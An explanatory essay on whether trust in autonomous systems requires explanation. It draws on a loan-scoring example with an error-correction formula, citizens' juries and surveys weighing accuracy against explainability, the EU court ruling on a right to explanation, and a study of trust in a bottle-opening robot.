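# Whether trust in autonomous systems requires explanation, and how errors are corrected in transparent and opaque systems

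## What trust, explanation and error correction mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions or takes actions without a person directing each one. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars and the programs banks use to score loan applications. People who depend on such a system may trust it because it can give reasons for what it does, or because it is usually right.

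Some systems are both accurate and explainable, so nobody has to choose between the two. The argument starts with cases where the more accurate system is the one people can't understand. Suppose a bank can install either of two programs that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. One gives reasons for each prediction and errs in 8% of cases. The other gives no reasons, works in a way nobody at the bank can follow, and errs in 5%. (These figures are invented, and the worked example below uses them again.) On accuracy alone, the bank should choose the second. But loan officers who can read the first program's reasons may catch some of its errors, and rejected applicants will want to know why they were turned down. Whether these benefits justify three more errors in every hundred cases depends partly on what people trust and partly on how well they correct errors.

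### Transparent and opaque systems, explanation and justification

A transparent system is one whose decision process a person can read and follow. The bank's talkative program might be a scorecard, which adds points for income, subtracts points for missed payments and approves anyone whose total is above a fixed threshold. A loan officer can redo the sum by hand. Some authors call such systems "interpretable" or "intelligible". A decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict, is a standard example of a readable model, but Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a tree with a thousand branching points is arguably no more readable than other models.

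People can see an opaque system's outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. The usual cause is complexity. A neural network's output may depend on millions of learned numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Secrecy also makes systems opaque. Even a ten-line scorecard is opaque to the applicant if the company that sells it refuses to publish it.

An explanation is an account of why the system produced this output rather than another, such as "The program refused you because you missed three payments last year, and with one missed payment it would have approved you." A justification gives grounds for thinking that an output is right, such as "On 10,000 past applications the program was right 95% of the time." Those grounds need not describe how the output came about. This justification may be an excellent reason for the bank to act on the refusal, but the applicant can't learn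 from it what to do differently. A loan officer can also have an explanation without a justification. If the scorecard took off forty points because the applicant lives on a certain street, the officer knows why the program refused the application and may conclude that the refusal was a bad decision.

Philosophers have based rival positions on this difference. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) contrasts two ways to establish that a system is reliable. One is transparency. The other is "computational reliabilism", in which people accept that they cannot see into the algorithm and look for outside indicators of reliability, such as technical robustness.

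A faithful explanation states what drove the decision. The scorecard's explanation is faithful because it is the sum that produced the decision. If the program marked the applicant down for the postcode but the bank's letter cites missed payments, the letter is unfaithful, even though it may sound sensible. This risk is greatest with post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque system has made its decision. Such a method might change one entry of the application at a time, check whether the decision changes, and report the entry that made the most difference. Ferrario and Loi describe methods of this kind as approximating the opaque model, and an approximation can be wrong about the particular case being explained.

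Trust, explanation and error correction all get harder with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. An agent asked to move a customer's mortgage to a cheaper lender would search for offers, compare them, fill in forms and send them off. Explaining the result means accounting for the whole series of choices, and an early mistake may not become apparent until many steps later.

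### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will do what is needed when something is at stake. This definition is close to the one in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in psychology, sociology and engineering. Lee and See argue that trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability, so it doesn't arise where nothing can go wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) therefore concludes that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. Many philosophers require more. Durán and Pozzi summarize the philosophical notion as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, which is why a friend can betray you but a light bulb, on most accounts, can't.

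Researchers usually measure trust through ratings. Reliance is whether a person follows the system's output or overrides it, which researchers measure by observation. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A loan officer relies on a program without trusting it if she rates it two out of seven but signs every verdict because forty files are waiting. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it.

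Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Lee and See open with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

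High trust in a system is not evidence that a person relies on it appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They warn that trust ratings do not reveal it, because a person may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them. High overall accuracy is not sufficient evidence either. An officer who signs everything from a program with 95% accuracy will be right 95% of the time but will catch none of its errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators look at objective performance and recovery from errors as well as ratings of confidence and trust.

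### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record to date, its reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the bank, performance is the share of correct predictions, and process is the scorecard. Purpose would come up if the vendor had designed the program for credit cards and the bank wanted to use it for mortgages.

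The two programs offered to the bank could easily have the same purpose. People who would buy the scorecard and people who would buy the program that gives no explanation disagree about how much weight to give process relative to performance.

Jacovi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using doctors as an example. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for each claim, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. They call the first kind of trust intrinsic, because it comes from reasoning the patient can observe, and the second, which comes from the track record, extrinsic. Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning and that it match the user's idea of how such a decision should be made. A layperson facing a specialist's problem may have no such idea, and then even a small, readable decision tree earns no intrinsic trust.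 Extrinsic trust is only as reliable as the test it is based on. A 5% error rate on last year's applicants is a poor guide to the error rate on this year's if half the town has since lost their jobs.

Those who base trust on performance can argue that everyone wanted a record of right answers in the first place, and that many users can't judge the reasoning anyway. Those who base it on process can reply that a record covers the cases somebody tested, while the reasoning gives some hint about the rest. Jacovi and colleagues give another argument for process. A model might be right half the time, no better than a coin, until an explanation shows that it does much better on some groups of loan applicants than on others. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a user now knows when to follow it. This seems the best general case for explanation, because it ties the value of reasons to something measurable.

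An explanation can also lower trust, and sometimes it should. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" when it results from the system's actual ability to do its job, and unwarranted when it results from something else, such as an attractive screen design. They propose testing this by deliberately making the system worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. By this standard, an explanation succeeds if it makes users trust a bad system less.

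In practice people draw on both kinds of information. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people pairs of fictitious systems and analysed almost 3,000 of their written answers about which they would trust and why. One of the four lines of reasoning identified was the "Black box rationale", a reluctance to trust what one cannot question and have explained. But respondents also gave accuracy as a reason. One disliked the loss of privacy from handing over personal data but expected the data to make the system more accurate. Lee and See add that people guess at a system's mechanism from its results and at its future results from its mechanism. They also cite research on trust between people which found that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile.

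### Can one trust a system and question it?

On one view, trusting a system means having stopped questioning it. That is an objection to earning trust by explanation, because asking for an explanation is a way of questioning the system.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't think about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests each step before putting weight on it, and so relies on the ground without trusting it. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* applies this view to programs that advise decision-makers. An explanation is useful only if the user keeps monitoring the program and thinks critically about the explanation, but trust disposes the user to stop doing so. Demanding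 both explanation and trust therefore requires incompatible attitudes from one person. Ferrario and Loi reach a similar conclusion. On their account, explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief then leads people to monitor it less. When an explanation succeeds in this sense, people are watching less closely when the system next makes an error.

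Nguyen describes trust as a general disposition not to question, which a person can interrupt for a moment without losing, so trusting a system still leaves room for checking it. A trusting officer might check every fiftieth file closely and sign the others. There is also some evidence that trusting people can be better than others at noticing failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See found the result unexpected, and it is only one experiment, but it counts against treating trust and inattention as the same thing.

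It is probably better for different people to hold the two attitudes. Ferrario and Loi suggest that the public can trust an AI system and its user as a pair precisely because the user does not trust the system completely. A patient, for instance, can rely on a doctor to question the system. *Attitudinal Tensions* itself raises the possibility of dividing the roles. It also accepts that, even where nobody reads explanations from day to day, investigators can use them after a harmful malfunction to find out what happened.

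### Correcting errors

Error correction has three steps: discovery, diagnosis and repair. Discovery is noticing that an output is wrong, as when a loan officer sees that the program has refused a nurse with a steady salary and no debts. Diagnosis is finding the cause, in this case that the program read a monthly salary as a yearly one. Repair is changing either the output, by approving the nurse's loan, or the system, by fixing how it reads salaries. Discovery needs no explanation if later events reveal the error, such as a borrower defaulting. One would expect a readable system to help most with diagnosis.

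For decisions with only two possible answers, a short formula gives the result of having people check a system. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that people put right, and *f* the share of its right outputs that they wrongly overturn. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The term *e*(1 − *c*) counts the system's errors that nobody caught, and (1 − *e*)*f* counts the errors that the checkers introduced. The restriction to two answers matters because it ensures that overturning a wrong "no" gives the right "yes". With more options, a checker could replace one wrong answer with another.

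The table works this through for 10,000 loan applications, with the bank's invented error rates and equally invented figures for the officers.

| Arrangement | System's errors left standing | Right outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque program, left alone | 500 | 0 | 5.00% |
| Transparent program, left alone | 800 | 0 | 8.00% |
| Transparent program, *c* = 50%, *f* = 1% | 400 | 92 | 4.92% |
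| Transparent program, *c* = 50%, *f* = 2% | 400 | 184 | 5.84% |

If officers catch half the errors and spoil 1% of the right outputs, the less accurate program comes out slightly ahead. If they spoil 2%, it falls clearly behind. The break-even point is about 1.1%. The result is so sensitive to this rate, *f*, because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate means many spoiled outputs. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officers are improving the results, since an officer who overturns five verdicts in a hundred may have removed five errors or added five.

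The comparison treats all errors as equally bad, although a bank may lose far more on an unpaid loan than on turning away a good customer. It also leaves the opaque program unsupervised, although an officer can read the application independently and overrule a verdict given without reasons. Readable reasons help only to the extent that they raise *c* or lower *f* beyond what officers would achieve without them.

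Real checkers can do much worse than these invented ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that the researchers had set to be right on exactly 75% of listings. Participants who saw only the system's overall verdict overrode 43.8% of its wrong answers and 32.2% of its right ones. With *e* = 25%, *c* = 43.8% and *f* = 32.2%, the formula gives a final error rate of 38.2%, compared with 25% for the system alone. Checking lowers the error rate only when *ec*, the errors removed, exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*, the errors added, and these participants added more than twice as many errors as they removed.

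Someone also has to override the output each time a fault recurs, whereas repairing the system removes the fault from every later case. Suppose that misread salaries cause half of the transparent program's errors. If a programmer corrects the salary field without breaking anything else, *e* falls from 8% to 4%. That is below the opaque program's 5%, even before officers review any files. The opaque program would gain just as much from such a repair if somebody could find out what to fix.

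## How two citizens' juries weighed explanation against accuracy

In the loan example, the bank chose between the two programs, but the decisions affected the applicants. In February 2019 two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, considered the same kind of choice from the point of view of the people affected. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses on a policy question, discuss it for several days and then vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the juries voted and why.

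The organisers picked 36 jurors, 18 in each city, from 451 applicants, so that the group roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the jurors' prior comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey. Each jury sat for five days, and three independent overseers checked the materials for bias towards accuracy or explanation.

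### The three systems and the votes

The jurors compared three systems. The first was an expert system, which applies explicit rules. Anyone could trace all its reasoning, but it was less accurate than a human expert. The second was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was as accurate as a human expert, and people could know which variables mattered but not how. The third was a deep learning system, a neural network with many layers, which was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation. The organisers set these accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to describe real products.

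Jurors voted on the three systems in four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and a criminal justice case in which much of the discussion was about who would reoffend.

| Scenario | Full explanation, below human level | Partial explanation, human level | No explanation, above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
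| Recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

The fully explained system never won a majority. Even in criminal justice, 21 of the 36 jurors preferred a system that was at least as accurate as a human expert. In recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the partly explained one, a difference that the combined total doesn't show.

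Some jurors valued explanations but still voted for the system that gave none. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors called an explanation very or fairly important, but only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten chose accuracy over an explanation they wanted.

### The jurors' reasons

Much of the discussion was about what the affected person could do with an explanation. A patient who gets a kidney can do very little with an explanation. As one group put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and that speed matters more. A rejected job applicant, however, could use the reasons to improve the next application, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. The few jurors who voted for the partly explained system in the medical scenarios did so because they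 thought some explanation might help a patient avoid a second stroke or improve the chance of getting a kidney.

Jurors also doubted that accuracy meant as much outside medicine. In recruitment, they saw no single best person for the job. One juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". These doubts may best explain the split in the votes. Showing that a program is more accurate than people requires a right answer to compare them against. Later tests can usually show whether a patient had a stroke, but a hiring program may be scored against past recruiters' choices, in which case a high score only means that it copies them well. A juror who suspects this has good reason to discount the accuracy figure and ask to see the reasoning. Some jurors shared the worry but drew the opposite conclusion, saying that human decisions in these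 fields are often biased too and that software might correct that.

A few of the jurors' reasons were about correcting errors. One group objected that nobody can interrogate the unexplained stroke system, so nobody can improve its results. One juror thought an explanation in kidney matching mattered only once a case had gone wrong and an enquiry had begun, which limits its use to diagnosing errors already discovered. Jurors also worried that doctors would lose their skills by relying on the machine, and asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. These concerns hardly affected the medical votes.

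The choice of witnesses may have affected the results. For the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a support worker at the Stroke Association. For the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. A rejected job applicant might have argued for explanation as vividly as a waiting patient can argue for accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which leaves the size of the gap between medicine and the other fields uncertain. Thirty-six people are also too few to estimate national opinion reliably.

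### Do high stakes favour explanation or accuracy?

A larger set of surveys seems to conflict with the criminal justice vote. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In most of them, participants simply rated how important it was that a system be explainable. They rated it as more important when a decision had serious consequences or allocated something scarce. One study varied both the stakes and the supply within a single application, such as an AI system allocating flu vaccine. On a five-point scale, high stakes raised the importance of explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49. In another study, people still rated explanation above "moderately important" for a system with 90% accuracy.

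In Studies 3B and 3C, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability. They read that the ideal system would have both, but that in practice more of one often means less of the other. They then moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five applications: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving seats to standby passengers.

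In 3B, 112 people gave 20 answers each, because they saw every application in four versions that combined high or low stakes with high or low scarcity. In 3C, each of the 1,344 participants saw only one of the four combinations. On the scale used, zero meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. People leaned towards accuracy in both, with an average of −0.36 in 3B and −0.32 in 3C. High stakes moved them further towards accuracy, by 0.42 in 3B and 0.28 in 3C, and so did high scarcity, by 0.30 and 0.15.

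High stakes therefore make people want more explanation but also make them more willing to give it up for accuracy. These findings are compatible because someone with a lot to lose wants more of everything that might help, and only a forced choice shows which they want most. But the effects in 3C were tiny: 0.06 of a standard deviation for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. Nussberger and colleagues suggest that people respond to stakes mainly when they can compare versions side by side, as they could in 3B.

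The kidney vote fits this pattern because the stakes were high, the kidneys were scarce and 92% chose accuracy. The criminal justice vote doesn't seem to fit, since a person's liberty is also a high stake, but several differences between the studies weaken the conflict. Nussberger and colleagues never asked anyone to trade accuracy against explanation in criminal justice, although their first study included parole review among the applications for which people thought explanation most important. They also raised the stakes while keeping the application the same. A deadlier flu makes a vaccine decision more important without making it less clear what a good decision would be, whereas moving from strokes to reoffending changes the stakes, the quality of the data and the use the person can make of the reasons.

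The slider's design favoured accuracy. The system at its explainable end was not accurate at all and therefore useless, whereas the jurors' fully explained system was only somewhat worse than an expert. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made people value accuracy more. In hiring, the one setting common to the juries and the slider studies, 29 of the 36 jurors chose a system that performed at or above human level. The two sets of results are compatible, but knowing that the stakes are high is not enough to predict which system people will want.

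### Later studies, and how the wording of accuracy affects trust

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) repeated the juries' choice as an online experiment with 468 people. Each participant played the part of someone choosing a system for an organisation in one of four settings: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring, or picking offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85% and an opaque one with 95%.

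People again favoured accuracy more in the medical setting. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high for the eye disease as for hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice. But their preference for accuracy was much weaker than the juries'. The study's statistical model implies that 36% to 50% of people choosing a medical system picked the most accurate one, depending on the other experimental conditions, compared with 23% to 35% for hiring. Perhaps the preference was weaker because an eye disease seems less urgent than a stroke. The participants also spent about seven minutes on the whole study, heard from no patients and were choosing on an organisation's behalf.

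Half the participants saw the systems' performance as accuracy rates, and the other half saw the same figures as error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. The researchers expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system, but the wording made no significant difference to the choice. However, participants who had read accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and rated it as more competent, by 0.17. These effects are small, but the systems were the same, so the extra trust was unwarranted in the sense that Jacovi and colleagues give the word.

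Not all medical surveys favour accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability carried 26.6% of the weight in people's preferences and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. In a Singapore survey of 596 people, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, explainability came second with 27.7%, behind responsibility, as respondents wanted doctors to remain responsible for treatment decisions. Both were conjoint surveys, in which people judge packages of features and researchers calculate how much each feature influenced their choices. The weights depend on the range of options offered, so accuracy will seem to matter little if every system in the survey is fairly accurate. People in a conjoint survey can also often choose an explanation without accepting more errors, an option the jurors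 did not have.

The largest recent study, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), used the same method with 1,919 American job seekers, who had a personal interest in the subject. Each chose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. Offering a "meaningful explanation" of the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 12.8 percentage points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, more than twice as much. Having a human make the decision, rather than the AI alone, raised it by 27.2 points, and the right to have a person review a rejection raised it by 15.6.

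Nobody in these studies was subject to the decisions of the system they picked. A juror who voted for the unexplained stroke system might, as a patient, insist on a second opinion. Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes because few systems yet offered people a real choice between levels of explainability, and they left open how attitudes translate into choices. A vote for explanation also doesn't show that the voter would read one, or that reading it would lead them to rely on the system appropriately. People may also use systems they object to. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 7.8% of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers who used it.

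### Reasons for explanation that do not depend on trust

Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a legal right to an explanation of every AI decision might go against both people's preferences and their interests. This conclusion is fair if explanations matter because people like them or because they produce trust. Some philosophers defend explanation on other grounds, and a majority vote for accuracy would not refute their arguments.

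In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to put their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. Someone who doesn't know why an office cut off her benefits can't point out that it misread her case or avoid the same result next year. The argument applies to hierarchical institutions that people can't simply choose to leave. Vredenburgh argues that people in these institutions need to know how the rules led to a decision and what justifies the rules. The jurors who wanted feedback for rejected applicants were defending much the same interest.

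On this account, a right protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat by restricting what decision-makers may do, provided that the downsides are tolerable. Lost accuracy can be one of those downsides. If explaining stroke diagnoses meant missing more strokes, that might well be intolerable, and the jurors' votes are some evidence that ordinary people think so. Missing a few good job candidates is easier to tolerate. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further and argue that a general right is often unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or badly targeted. Their objection is strongest where the person can do nothing with the reasons, as in kidney matching, and weakest where the person has a decision to contest.

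Another argument is about power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that those who govern others have proper authority only if people can know that they have it. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the view, private companies also govern when they use software to police what people do online. Opaque systems threaten this public knowledge because nobody can tell whether the power behind them is being used properly.

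Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations first to the political community. They need not explain every decision to the person concerned, but they must be able to account to the public for how they decide. This differs in practice from Vredenburgh's argument, because a lender that sends each refused applicant a clear letter may serve that applicant's self-advocacy while the public learns nothing about whether the scoring is fair overall. A published investigation of the scoring could inform the public without telling the applicant why they were refused.

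Neither argument depends on explanations increasing trust, and there is some evidence that the public shares the concerns behind them. Wang and colleagues found that the value job seekers placed on an appeal differed by less than three percentage points between a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejects 30%. The value they placed on an explanation differed by less than five. If job seekers wanted an appeal only because it reverses mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The result is consistent with people valuing fair procedure partly for its own sake, but it doesn't prove this, since applicants may doubt that appeals work in a company whose system makes so many mistakes.

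### The credit check that became a right to explanation

Lawyers disputed for years whether European law contains a right to explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows them by contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" occurs only in the preamble, which, as van der Veer and colleagues pointed out in 2021, is not binding. (American law was already more definite about loans, since lenders there have to give specific reasons when they refuse one.)

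The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had. It lost but gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, reasoning that she had been told enough.

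She had learned that the agency gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her also showed very good credit standing, although the real assessment had led to the refusal. If the Austrian court's account is right, the explanation was easy to understand but clearly unfaithful, because it could not have been the reason for the decision.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the year around her assessment.

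The European judges, by contrast, held on 27 February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough by itself, nor is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

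The Court's reasons are close to Vredenburgh's. People who don't understand why a system decided against them can't effectively use their right to state their case or contest the decision. The Court also held that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally excluded access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the regulation.

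This standard doesn't seem to rule out opaque systems, since a post hoc method can show how different data would have changed a score. If someone reads that she would have got the contract with two fewer changes of address, she can notice that the agency has confused her with a previous tenant. She has then found the error and partly diagnosed it, using knowledge about her own life that the agency lacked. However, her complaint may correct only her own score, and she can't rerun the program to see whether the explanation is faithful. She depends on an authority or a court that can examine the system to check that.

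## How explanations changed trust in a robot that opens medicine bottles

The jurors and job seekers chose between systems that existed only as descriptions. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed people a real robot that opens medicine bottles. The robot behaved the same way for everyone, and only the explanation that came with it varied. It has a transparent part and an opaque part, and either can control it alone, so the researchers could test which part contributed more to opening bottles and which contributed more to people's trust.

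Opening a safety cap is difficult for a robot and also difficult to explain. A video of someone opening a bottle shows the hand turning the cap but not how hard it presses, and the pressing may be what releases the lock.

### How the robot chooses its next action

The robot learned from people who wore a glove with 26 force sensors and opened three bottles a total of 64 times. One bottle had an ordinary cap. People had to push the second bottle's cap before twisting it and pinch the third's at particular points.

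The transparent part is a planner that works with named actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull. It treats each demonstration as a sentence and each action as a word. From the 64 demonstrations, a learning program worked out a grammar, a set of rules for which actions can follow which, and with what probability. In a small example from Edmonds and colleagues, every sequence starts with a grasp and ends with a twist and a pull, but the action after the grasp is a push with probability 0.6 and a pinch with probability 0.4. When the planner runs alone, it picks its next action at random with those probabilities. Anyone can read the rules and see which actions they allow. But the planner has no information from touch, so in this example it would try to push 60% of the time even if the cap needed a pinch.

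The opaque part is a neural network that predicts the next action from touch. A robot's gripper is not a hand, and its sensors produce four numbers where the glove produces 80, so the robot can't simply copy the forces that people used. The network gets round this in three stages:

- It learns to compress the glove's 80 numbers into eight that keep the essential information.
- It learns to convert the gripper's four numbers into the eight that a human hand would have produced after the same action.
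- From those eight numbers and the current action, it calculates a probability for each possible next action.

In effect, the network predicts what a human demonstrator would do next if their hand felt what the gripper senses. It uses no information from before the current action, so it can fail to track which step it has reached in a long sequence.

An algorithm called a generalized Earley parser combines the two parts. For a single step, the idea is roughly

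score of an action = planner's probability × touch network's probability

Suppose the robot has grasped the cap, and the planner gives a probability of 0.6 to a push and 0.4 to a pinch. If the touch network gives 0.1 to a push and 0.6 to a pinch, multiplying these gives the push a score of 0.06 and the pinch 0.24, so the robot pinches. An action that the grammar forbids has a probability of zero, so the robot won't choose it whatever the gripper senses. The real algorithm applies the same principle to whole sequences of actions rather than one step at a time.

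### Which part opened the bottles

The researchers tested the planner alone, the touch network alone and the combination. Each version made 31 attempts on each of five bottles, for a total of 465. Three bottles came from the demonstrations. The other two were new to the robot, one with an ordinary cap and one with a push-and-twist cap of a different size, shape and feel.

The combination of planner and touch network had the highest success rate on every bottle, and success rates fell as the locks became more complex. Over all five bottles, the combination did significantly better than the planner alone (p = 0.0015) and the touch network alone (p < 0.001). The planner and the network did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.72). The planner did slightly better on the familiar bottle with an ordinary cap, while the network did better on the bottle with the pinch lock, because finding the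 right grip depends on feel. On the new bottles, the planner did about as well as on familiar ones of the same type, but the network did much worse because its training had tied it to the feel of particular caps.

The combined robot therefore has a kind of built-in error correction. When one part favours a wrong action, the other can outweigh it before the robot moves, so no one has to notice the mistake.

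### What people saw and how they rated the robot

For the trust experiment, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the display of forces, which left 150 in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed to open it once.

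One group saw only the videos. A second also saw the planner's sequence of steps, updated as the robot acted. A third saw a live picture of the gripper, whose palm turned from green to red as the force increased. A fourth saw both displays. The fifth read a short text after each video about why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote these texts based on the robot's plan. In one, reproduced in Edmonds's *Learning How and Why* (2021), the robot says it succeeded because it "pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice".

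Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they predicted which of eight actions would come next. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Explanation shown with the videos | Mean trust rating | Correct predictions |
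|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Both groups that saw the live steps gave significantly higher trust ratings than the group without an explanation and the group that read the text. No other differences in trust were significant. Adding the forces to the steps raised the average trust rating by less than a point. In the prediction task, the two groups that saw the steps and the group that read the text all did significantly better than the group without an explanation.

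The low trust rating for the text is surprising, because the text named the same kind of actions as the display of steps. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that people trusted the live display more because it was more detailed and kept pace with the robot, which made the robot seem to be deciding rationally at each step. The experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of timing, since the text was both vaguer and later. Testing a live but vague display, or a detailed report given afterward, would show which matters more.

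People who had read the text predicted the robot's actions better than those given no explanation, but they trusted it no more. Edmonds and colleagues treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, on the assumption that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. But a person may confidently predict that a robot is about to drop the bottle, and that gives them no reason to trust it. The prediction task therefore seems better regarded as a measure of understanding.

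The evidence on understanding is also statistically stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and the more pairs researchers compare, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance. A strict correction for ten comparisons lowers the usual significance threshold from p = 0.05 to p = 0.005. None of the differences in trust would meet that threshold, since the smallest p-value is 0.019. Two of the differences in prediction would still be significant, those between each group that saw the steps and the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004).

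People who saw only the forces did not trust the robot significantly more than people who saw no explanation, but they also did not trust it significantly less than people who saw the steps. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that showing the steps increases trust more than showing the forces.

### Why the trusted part need not be the useful part

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a system that most increase trust are not necessarily those that most improve performance. The touch network was important for opening the hardest bottle, but the display based on the planner produced most of the gain in trust. They explain that performing well and earning trust are different goals. Training rewarded the network for predicting the right action, and its calculations did not have to make sense to people. The planner's steps, however, have names that people already use when they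 open a bottle.

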